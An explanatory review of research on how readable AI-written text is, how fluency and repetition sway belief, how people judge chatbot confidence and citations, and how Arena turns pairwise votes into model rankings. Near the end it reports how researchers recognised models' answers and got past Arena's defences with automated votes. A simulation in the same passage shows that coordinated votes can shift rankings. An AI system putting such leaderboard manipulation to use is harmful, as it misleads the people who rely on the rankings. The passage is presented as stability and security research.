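Most of the benefit came from the hardest material. For excerpts from medical papers the gain was 14.6 points, against 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. The largest gain on a single question was 38 points, for a passage about a lung disease. The original mentioned "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma". The rewrite described this as damage to the lung tissue from emphysema and explained that emphysema "damages the air sacs in the lungs". People did worse with the rewrite on some other questions, and the study was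 too small to show whether this was due to chance or because the rewrite distorted the content.

Guidroz and colleagues had a language model rate readability, after adjusting its instructions to bring its ratings closer to human ratings of 129 pairs of texts. They had rejected Flesch-Kincaid, an older readability formula, because changes in its scores did not match people's judgements well. A second model checked each rewrite for lost, added or distorted claims. The team then had Gemini revise the simplification instructions 824 times, and scored each version by readability minus errors. The gain in comprehension is some evidence that an automatic readability score can help improve text when combined with a check on the content, but the team did not report whether people understood the highest-scoring texts best.

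The rewrites also raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.24 and their rating of how easy the task was by 0.33, both on five-point scales. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that a gain in confidence "is not a good proxy for comprehension". Confidence and accuracy both rose on average, so confidence was a correct guide to whether simplification helped overall. It was a less reliable guide to which subjects benefited. Confidence rose significantly for literature and biology, which are not among the subjects where the researchers highlight a gain in accuracy.

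*From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) also found benefits from simpler AI writing. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors for a short statement explaining to scientists in other fields why their research matters. Markowitz had GPT-4 write these statements for 800 papers, using their abstracts and the journal's guidance. GPT-4's statements contained more everyday words than the human-written ones, by 0.87 standard deviations, and were more readable by 0.37 standard deviations on Flesch Reading Ease, which is calculated from the same text features as Flesch-Kincaid. In the comprehension experiment, 250 people each read five statements drawn at random from 20 pairs, seeing either the GPT-4 or the human version of each.

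People did better with the GPT-4 versions on a combined measure of comprehension, but nearly all the evidence came from the part that asked them to summarise the research in their own words. Their summaries scored 0.92 on average after the GPT-4 versions and 0.72 after the human ones. On the other part, a multiple-choice question, the estimates correspond to about 65% and 60% correct, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). Two OpenAI models marked the summaries with no information about which version people had read, but they may have given higher scores to wording that readers had picked up from GPT-4, which is also an OpenAI model.

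People's sense of understanding changed more clearly, rising by almost one point on a seven-point scale. Which version people read accounted for about 9% of the variation in how much they said they understood, about 3% of the variation in their written summaries and 0.2% of the variation in their answers to the multiple-choice question. Markowitz chose the 20 pairs with the largest differences in everyday vocabulary, so a typical pair would probably show smaller effects.

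GPT-4 text got better readability scores than human text in both Guo's experiment and Markowitz's, but readers understood the human text better in Guo's and the GPT-4 text better in Markowitz's. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments used different kinds of human writing for comparison. Guo's human authors had written for the public, so they had already done much of the simplifying. Markowitz's human texts came from *PNAS* and were written for other scientists, and Guidroz's originals included journal papers and contracts, so simplifying these texts could help readers more. A better score may correctly reflect shorter words and sentences, but whether these help depends on what was stopping people from understanding the text.

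### Different readers of the same text

A readability formula gives a text the same score no matter who reads it. In *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when readers differ in how much they know. They chose 10 scientific papers that had been popular on Reddit and prepared summaries of each at three levels of difficulty, the hardest of which used sentences from the paper. A science writer wrote the simpler versions for the first study, GPT-3 generated them for the second, and GPT-3.5 for the third. Around 200 people took part in each study. Every summary had five sections that opened only when clicked, so the researchers could see which ones people skipped.

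Readers who had never heard of a topic reported the most benefit from simple text. In the first study, they rated the simplest version about 1.5 points easier than the hardest on a five-point scale and said they understood it better. Readers who knew the most about a topic rated all three versions similarly for ease and interest, but they skipped more of the simplest version than of the hardest, by 0.68 of a section in the first study and 0.90 in the second. Across all the studies and readers, the most skipped section was the one on the research's limitations.

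Ratings alone would not have shown this. It is less clear how much the skipping matters, because a reader who already knows a field may not need every section, and August and colleagues asked people how well they understood the summaries without testing them. The evidence about knowledgeable readers is also thin. In the first study, only 26 of 597 readings came from the most knowledgeable group, and people judged their own familiarity with each topic.

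The simple versions in the first two studies also contained less information. By the researchers' count, the science writer's simplest summaries kept 48% of the pieces of information in the hardest versions, and GPT-3's kept 42%. In the third study, the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to explain details instead of dropping them. Its simplest summaries kept 98% of the information but ran to roughly 1,000 words, about twice as long as the hardest ones. Their advantage in ease was smaller and remained significant only for people who knew nothing about the topic. The most knowledgeable readers no longer skipped significantly more of the simplest version, though people with moderate knowledge skipped more of the middle one.

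A text can be easy to read partly because its author left things out. In the warfarin example, deleting a long sentence about bleeding would improve the Flesch-Kincaid score of the chatbot's answer. It might also improve the patient's rating of the answer, since she wouldn't know what was missing.

### Constructions that formulas overlook

Text from newer models may be hard to read in ways that syllable counts don't measure. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that earlier laboratory studies had linked to slower or more effortful reading. These include lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("this asymmetry bites"), stacks of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), long gaps between grammatically related words, clauses that drop an optional "that", and unusual combinations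 of words.

The researchers collected casual chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models in September and October 2026. Nine were at or near the frontier, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. For comparison, they used human writing of roughly similar kinds, such as film subtitles and good student essays. They also translated the models' sentences into Japanese and back to get paraphrases with much the same meaning. If a construction became rarer in the paraphrases, the model had probably used it when a plainer alternative was available.

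All nine leading models used unusual word combinations, and paired inanimate subjects with lively verbs, more often than the human writing. Most also left longer gaps between related words and stacked more nouns together. The excess over the machine-translated paraphrases was larger in chats and coding sessions than in essays. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because machine translation tends to replace unusual phrasing with common phrasing whoever wrote the original. But translation can't explain the whole effect, because text from older Llama models changed little when it went through the same process.

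Flesch-Kincaid can be misleading here because it can rate a strange sentence as easier than a plain one. It gives "This asymmetry bites" a grade level of 9.2 and the plainer "This asymmetry causes an issue" a grade level of 10.0. Perplexity is better suited to this problem, and Clark and colleagues used a version of it to detect unusual combinations of words.

They suggest that the cause is how companies now train models for mathematics and programming. In this training, software checks whether the final answer is right, and no human reader has to follow the text. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, which makes short, dense expression useful. Training on human ratings would be a less likely cause, because it has tended to reward longer answers. Three versions of a model called Olmo fit this account. The difficult constructions were least common in the basic version,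 more common in the version trained to follow instructions, and most common in the version trained to reason.

Clark and colleagues could not retrain a leading model to test the idea, so they used a small one, with 1.5 billion parameters. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into a sentence. A correct sentence earned 1 point, minus a small penalty, λ, for each token (a word or piece of a word). With λ at 0.03, a correct sentence of 11 tokens earned 0.67 and one of 10 tokens earned 0.70. A correct sentence therefore earned slightly more with "the book the professor wrote" than with "the book that the professor wrote".

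Some runs added a second penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model's behavior. In theory, training should then multiply the odds of producing the shorter version by e^(λΔ/β), where Δ is the number of tokens it saves. With β at 0.04 and one token to save, a λ of 0.03 roughly doubles the odds and a λ of 0.1 multiplies them by 12. In practice, a higher λ did make the model produce shorter versions more often. Without the second penalty, even the smallest λ made it drop "that" more than 98% of the time. Human writers sometimes keep the word and sometimes drop it, and are more likely to keep it when what follows is hard to predict.

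The habit spread only a little beyond the constructions used in training. The model also began to drop "that" from phrases such as "sure that the door was locked" and "so that we could follow along". Of four less similar constructions, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only when the second penalty was not applied. The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar, but not that this happened to the leading models, whose training is far more varied.

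Clark and colleagues counted features of text but did not test comprehension. Readers may slow down at "calendar it" and still understand it, and people who use these models every day may get used to the style. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, so the trend is not all in one direction. To find out whether the constructions do any harm, researchers could give some people a model's original reply and others a careful paraphrase, then ask both groups the same questions.

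## Does fluent wording make wrong answers more believable?

Ease of reading can affect what people believe as well as what they understand. The usual explanation is that when something such as clear print, smooth wording or repetition makes a statement easy to take in, readers get a vague feeling that it is familiar or right. They usually don't know where the feeling came from, and if they have no better way to judge the statement, they count the feeling in its favour. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people are more sensitive to such feelings than to their causes. Ease from a coherent argument can therefore have the same effect as ease from text in a readable colour.

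The patient on warfarin may have read "take with food" on many ibuprofen packets. When the chatbot tells her a short course is fine with food, the sentence could feel familiar, and therefore right, although it is wrong for her.

### Repetition, colour and rhyme

*The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes the classic 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino. People rated 40 statements, some true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). In a second session they rated 20 of the same statements mixed with 20 new ones, and gave the repeated statements higher ratings. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Some people may reason that a statement they have heard before is probably true, but the effect also appears when people don't recognise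 the statement. Begg and colleagues found it in 1992 even for statements that the experimenters had labelled false.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied how easy statements were to read without repeating any of them. They tested 229 students on 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", shown on a white screen in colours that were easier or harder to read. The students judged the easier statements true more often than chance and the harder ones at chance level, but the effect was only 0.13 standard deviations. In two online studies, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found that people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, they combined these studies with earlier ones and concluded that the effect of colour may be less robust than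 psychologists had thought.

In an experiment on rhyme, people found "Birds of a feather flock together" more believable than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". But "conjointly" is an odd word for a proverb, so suspicion of the second version may partly explain the result.

The evidence on repetition is much stronger. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), after correcting for a tendency of small studies to report large effects. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement gets a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time. An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found 0.39 when comparing ratings of the same statement before and after repetition,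 and 0.53 when comparing repeated statements with new ones. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people some statements 27 times and found that more repetition strengthens belief further.

Most of these studies used trivia that people were unlikely to know. For news headlines, Ye and colleagues found an effect of only 0.17. The effect was also smaller when people had to judge whether each statement was true on first reading it (0.10) than when they did an unrelated task (0.42). General warnings that some statements might be false made no significant difference. Information about particular statements, such as feedback that a claim was wrong, could reverse the effect, so that people believed repeated falsehoods less than new statements. Simple "false" labels did not reliably help, but only five results tested them. If these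 findings carry over to chatbots, a standing notice that the system can make mistakes would do little to help our patient, and telling her what is wrong with the sentence about ibuprofen would help more.

### When ease is a reasonable guide

People may judge truth by how easy a statement is to take in because this often serves them well. Reber and Unkelbach point out that the Great Pyramid has one true height and any number of false ones, so people are likely to meet the true figure repeatedly. True statements also tend to fit together, which makes them easier to take in, and most speakers try to say what they believe. People can also unlearn the habit. In an experiment by Unkelbach, participants first saw a series of statements in which the easy-to-read ones were false. They then judged hard-to-read statements true more often than easy-to-read ones.

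Reber and Unkelbach calculate how accurate people would be if they used ease as a guide to statements they had met before. Let t be the share of these statements that are true and j the share that people judge true:

accuracy = t × j + (1 − t) × (1 − j)

In one experiment, people judged about 60% of repeated statements true. If 90% of the statements they meet are true, their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%. Relying on ease is more accurate than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, whenever more than half of the statements are true.

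The calculation assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy to process. Of 100 statements, people accept 54 of the 90 true ones and 6 of the 10 false ones, or 60% of each. Their accuracy is above chance only because most of the statements are true. Ease of processing would help them find the false statements only if those were harder to read.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "Made with AI"* that polished prose used to be an imperfect sign of competence because it took education and editing to produce, whereas a language model can write it easily. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are correct and that 90% of the correct ones are polished. If only 45% of the wrong answers are polished, 72 of the 81 polished answers are correct, or 89%, so a polished answer deserves extra trust. If 90% of the wrong answers are polished too, 72 of the 90 polished answers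 are correct, or 80%, the same as for all 100 answers.

Believing a chatbot that is usually right can still be reasonable. But Reber and Unkelbach's calculation treats believing a falsehood and rejecting a truth as equally bad. For a patient on warfarin, wrongly believing that ibuprofen is safe could be far worse than wrongly doubting it.

### Fluent translations with the wrong meaning

People who evaluate machine translation have long rated fluency separately from adequacy, which is whether the translation keeps the meaning of the original. Someone who can't read the original can easily judge fluency but usually can't judge adequacy. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because of an inaccurate translation on Facebook.

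Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how readers respond to each kind of error. They showed people in the United States machine translations of five news passages and asked how much they trusted each translation and the system. After each one, participants saw a human translation and could revise their ratings. Everyone read the same good translations of four passages, but the translation of the fourth passage in the sequence varied. For that passage, 29 people saw a good translation, 28 saw one that was fairly fluent but misleading, and 32 saw one that was clumsy but closer to the right meaning.

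Martindale and Carpuat expected the misleading translation to damage trust the most. In an earlier experiment on face recognition, people lost more trust when they accepted a system's wrong suggestion than when they rejected one. But participants reacted strongly to the clumsy translation and were much less concerned about the misleading one, even though they had the human translation to compare it with.

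Participants had good reason to distrust the clumsy translation. They had to choose between two opposite summaries of each passage, and half of those who got all the other questions right chose the wrong summary for the clumsy translation. They would have done as well by guessing, so the translation was of little use to them, however much of the original meaning it preserved. For the misleading translation, the researchers kept only people who chose the summary that matched its false meaning, to make sure it had misled them.

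The result also depends on a single passage. The clumsy translation was rated fairly low for adequacy as well as fluency, so the experiment did not completely separate the two. The groups differed from the start: 57% of those who saw the misleading translation already had a positive view of machine translation, against 31% of those who saw the clumsy one. Fluent but misleading output was rare, making up about 1% of 43,911 segments from the translation systems that supplied the examples. At that rate, fluency could be a fairly good sign that a translation was usable, but readers who relied on it could still miss the worst errors.

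### What people think a model knows

A translation system that shows only its output gives readers no sign of its confidence. The probabilities a language model assigns to possible answers are a usable measure of its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this information people get from the text alone.

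In the study, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now old. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. The 301 participants each read explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the model's confidence.

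The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence in them. To measure it, Steyvers and colleagues compared each with the share of answers that were correct. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence and calculated

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose someone is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 36 are correct, and 60% confident in another 40, of which 20 are correct. Their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 0.3 in the first group and 0.1 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.22.

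The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can tell correct answers from wrong ones. This ability is scored as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

With the models' ordinary explanations, people's calibration error was much larger than the models' own. On the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they were too confident. They were also poor at spotting wrong answers:

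| Model | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at this.

The choice of questions probably made people look more overconfident than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who had learned from experience that chatbots are usually right would have overestimated them here. The choice of questions can't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that measure depends only on how they ranked the answers.

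A second experiment varied the explanations. Each began with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and was long (typically 64 to 115 words), short (24 to 34 words) or just a statement of the answer and the model's confidence. People were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the analysis favoured no real difference.

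This is evidence about length more than fluency, since the short explanations were also well written. A longer explanation contains more apparent reasons, and people may have been responding to those, even though the reasons could be worthless. In one example, the question was what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

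Steyvers and colleagues then reanalysed their existing responses, keeping only those where the wording matched the model's actual confidence. When the model's confidence was low, for instance, they kept ratings from people who had read "I am not sure" and discarded those from people who had read "I am sure". Both gaps were narrower for all three models than with the ordinary explanations. So people can use a warning in the text if it appears on the answers the model is unsure about.

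It did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone with no better answer and nobody to ask, whereas the patient could call her pharmacist.

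### Citations and perceived usefulness

Citations in an AI search engine's answer let readers check it, but they can mislead readers who don't follow the links. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the citations of four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The engines with more accurate citations tended to get lower ratings for fluency and usefulness, possibly because some engines copied closely from their sources, which made sentences easy to support but less relevant to the question. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, and all of them date from early 2023.

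### Can readers spot fluent falsehoods?

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 81 people, none of them experts in the topics. Each person read three short academic summaries, about the history of silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated how factual each was from 0 to 10. The researchers wrote false versions that matched the true ones in length and tone but included invented details such as a "Hua Dynasty". One summary had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified.

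| What readers saw | Average rating of false text | Average rating of true text |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) |
| "Made with AI" | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) |
| Count of verified claims | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) |

Without a label, readers rated the false text slightly higher, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.43). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to fluency, and some participants mentioned it, including one who said that the texts "sound believable and well written". But the experiment had no clumsy version for comparison, so it can't show that people would have spotted the same falsehoods in worse prose.

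A more serious problem is that the topics differed between true and false text. Without a label, the true text was always about quantum computing and the false texts were about silk and matcha. With the banner, the topics were swapped. Suppose that readers rated true text 0.58 points higher than false text whatever the label, and rated anything about quantum computing 1.08 points lower than the other topics. True text would then score 0.50 points lower than false text without a label and 1.66 points higher with the banner, which are exactly the gaps in the table. Any two gaps could be fitted this way, so the match doesn't show that the topics were responsible. But readers may have had some ability to spot the falsehoods without a label, and the banner may not have improved it.

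The panel produced a gap of 4.15 points, which is too large to be explained by a topic difference of that size. But the researchers had set the panel to be right every time, so this result mainly shows that people follow a correct signal. They also tested real software for producing the signal on 200 AI answers. It was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from false ones, scoring 0.535 on the scale Steyvers and colleagues used for discrimination.

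However, Ye and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis in which people could generally tell real news from fake. This is compatible with the illusory truth effect, because repetition raised belief in true and false statements by similar amounts, so readers can still rate the true ones higher. Repetition also did not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. Fake news may often be easier to catch than a chatbot's mistakes, since a reader can compare a headline with what she knows about politics or how newspapers write. She may not know enough about medicine to spot a wrong statement about whether two drugs are safe together.

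## How do pairwise votes become a ranking, and how stable is it?

Readers who can't tell whether an answer is true may still find it easy to say which of two answers they prefer. Arena, a public voting website, ranks AI models from such choices. The platform picks which two models answer, so a model's admirers can't select it in order to vote for it. It also hides the models' names until after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway anyone who doesn't recognise its style. Visitors can keep chatting with both models before voting for one, a tie or "both are bad".

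### From votes to scores

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this by giving every model a score, s, and assuming that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Software then finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Arena stretches the scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A leads B by D points,

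probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If A leads B by 100 points, its expected share of decisive votes is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1/1.56, or about 64%, which is odds of 1.78 to 1. With a 10-point lead, A should win only 51.4%. If B also leads a third model, C, by 100 points, the odds multiply to 3.16 to 1, so A should beat C 76% of the time. This is how Arena can rank two models that voters have never compared directly.

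Arena usually counts a tie as half a win for each model, so the 64% is a share of points. A model with 46 wins, 36 ties and 18 losses gets 46 points from wins and 18 from ties, or 64 out of 100, though it won 72% of the votes that weren't ties.

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change them. Arena has set the level of the scale by fixing one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. A ranking therefore puts models in order but does not show that any of them is good enough. One model would still come first even if every model on the site told the patient on warfarin that ibuprofen was safe.

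### Do voters agree with experts?

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes against more careful judgement. They drew 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley, acting as experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The students checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle.

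| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Crowd agrees with expert 1 | Crowd agrees with expert 2 | Experts agree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues think the experts disagreed mostly because some questions have no right answer. They attribute most of the remaining gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

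These rates look high partly because GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles. Against Llama 2, the crowd preferred it 81.2% of the time and expert 1 preferred it 89.4% of the time. Two people choosing independently at those rates would agree in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 of cases, or 74.6%, slightly more than the crowd and the expert did. In the other three comparisons of crowd and expert, agreement was 5 to 12 points better than this baseline. (The calculation assumes that every judgement named a winner, and ties would lower the baseline.)

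The crowd and the experts put the models in the same order in both sets of battles, which is the better evidence for the method. Averaging many votes can produce the right order even when individual voters often err, unless they share a bias, such as a preference for length, formatting or citations. But GPT-4 Turbo was clearly stronger than both opponents, and models at the top of the ranking are often much closer in strength.

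### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Voters can indicate that neither answer is good enough only by pressing the "Both are bad" button. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied whether voters' standards for using it changed. They analyzed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of unchanging models, which were either dated versions that developers had promised not to alter or models whose published files were fixed.

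For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The average share was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs were compared often in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The relative results held steady in 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes. The stronger model in a pair won about 66.5% of decisive votes, with a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13), while rejections rose by 1.91 points a month. The relative results were less stable in 2023, with the stronger model's share dropping by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when there were few votes and models.

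To explain how one kind of verdict can move without the other, Chen and colleagues assume that a voter sees a quality q in each answer and has an acceptance threshold, r. The voter rejects both answers when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose a voter rates answer A at 6 and answer B at 7. With a threshold of 6.5, the voter chooses B. If the threshold rises to 7.5, the vote becomes "both are bad", although the voter still thinks B is better. A voter who reads more closely and spots more flaws could also reject both, because q falls. Chen and colleagues call people pickier in either case, since votes can't separate the two.

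The formula alone doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, because a higher threshold also changes which comparisons end in a decisive vote. The prediction of stability comes from older psychology research, which found that people compare two things side by side more consistently than they judge one thing against a remembered standard.

Rejections could also rise because people ask harder questions, because a company changes how it runs a model, or because the website changes. Chen and colleagues tested these explanations in 28 versions of the analysis, and the estimate stayed between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month. It was 1.30 even for easy, single-question prompts in English. Individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month among the 24,508 voter identifiers seen over at least a month. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month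 later they arrived, which suggests they had formed their standards elsewhere.

Some doubt remains about the cause. Each identifier comes from a network address, so it may cover several people. The records contain no text, so questions may have become harder in ways that labels for language, subject and difficulty miss. The average quality of Arena's models also rose at an almost constant rate over time, so the data can't show that exposure to better AI raised people's standards.

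The rejection rate would still have been a poor measure of progress. An average model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. A company that kept its model unchanged would have seen rejections rise and might have concluded that something had broken.

Chen and colleagues corrected for this by using unchanged models as a reference. For each of 18 such models, they used pairs that did not include the model to estimate how harsh voters were each month, then subtracted that estimate from the model's own results. For example, if rejections rose by 8 points on one model's pairs and by 7 points on the reference pairs, the corrected rise would be 1 point. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

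The correction removes any change that all the models share, whatever caused it, so it is useful for finding out whether one model has got worse. But if people now need more from AI, the corrected figure wouldn't show it, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the uncorrected figure too. The usual scores can't show it either. In the Bradley-Terry ratings that Chen and colleagues calculated, a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, the same as a tie between two excellent answers.

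### When one score per model is not enough

Giving each model one score also fixes the odds for every pair. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that these odds are wrong for closely related models. Scores based on how Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B each did against the same other models imply that the 70B model should win 60.3% of decisive votes between them. When the two met directly, it won 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes.

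Bakshi and colleagues allowed for this by adding a multiplier, k:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (s_A − s_B)

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model sets k to 1 for every pair. Relative to unrelated models, the estimates of k from 1.8 million votes were 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

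A likely reason is that near-copies share most of their strengths and habits, so voters decide on the few details that differ. Most cooks would prefer a corrected edition of a cookbook to the original, but they would split by taste if choosing between either edition and a book on another cuisine. Bakshi and colleagues found that the effect was larger for models whose answers had similar wording and formatting, though they couldn't show that this similarity caused it. The effect for versions of one model also depends on how ties are treated, and fell from 1.37 to 1.21 when they kept all ties in the analysis.

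Correcting for family resemblance barely changed the ranking based on these votes. No model moved by more than 8 points, because about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. The error matters more to a company deciding whether a new version is better than the old one, because the scores will make the two look closer than they are. The company can avoid this by having people compare the two versions directly. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that about 260 of these direct votes would typically give the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

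### How few votes can change the order?

First place can depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a fast way to find the votes that matter most, then removed them and recalculated the scores. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the version in second place had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

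This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. The two leaders were also nearly tied, so swapping them would make little practical difference. The same problem occurs in sport, where removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in an NBA ranking.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three well-chosen votes could also change the leader, but changing up to 30 votes at random hardly affected the overall order. Across several datasets, it took about 13 times as many changes on average to put one model above another by more than the margins of error. These results are a better reason to treat close models as tied than to ignore the whole ranking.

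The ranking from MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.74%, to change the leader. Experts judged the answers to 80 questions designed to distinguish between models. This may explain the stability, but MT-bench also compared only six models, which makes near-ties less likely.

Careless voting is a more ordinary risk, though nobody knows how many real voters are careless. If 10% of voters click at random, a model that would have won 64% of votes wins 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 62.6%, and its lead shrinks from 100 points to about 89. Random votes tend to narrow gaps without reversing them, but they also add noise, so models with close scores can swap places. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10% of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and followed three models.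 One stayed 21st, one rose from 39th to 34th and one fell from 36th to 41st.

Hostile voters can do more damage because they all push in the same direction. A developer can often recognise its own model's writing by checking how probable each word is under that model. Zhao and colleagues tested this on three models and correctly identified at least 91% of each model's answers. In a simulation, giving 10% of votes to a favoured model moved Llama 2 7B from 21st to 17th and Mistral 7B from 36th to 29th. In October 2024, they also got past the website's defences with software that submitted 100 votes automatically, all of them ties to avoid distorting the results.

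Removing voters who disagree with the majority would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues had four committed computer science students judge answers to open questions such as how to improve the education system. Their agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On such questions, a filter based on agreement could throw out sincere votes along with careless ones.

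### The Leaderboard Illusion dispute

Companies may be able to influence which scores the public sees, even if every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models and argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and Arena was defending its own product when it replied.

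| Criticism from Singh and colleagues | Reply from Arena |
|---|---|
| An unstated policy let a few companies test many private variants. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. | The policy has been public since March 2024. Any developer may test variants, and large companies have more of them. |
| Companies can inflate their scores by publishing only the best variant. | The effect is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes arrive. |
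| Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. | The margins of error overlap, so this is ordinary noise. |
| Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while fully open-source models received 8.9%. | Open models make up 40.9% once models such as Llama and Gemma are included. |
| Some companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, against 3.3% for the company Reka. | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the experience for users. |
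| Training on Arena data raised a model's win rate by 112% on a related test, ArenaHard. | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it can't show what human voters would do. |
| Arena silently retired 205 models but officially listed only 47. | Arena will explain retirements more clearly and mark retired models. |

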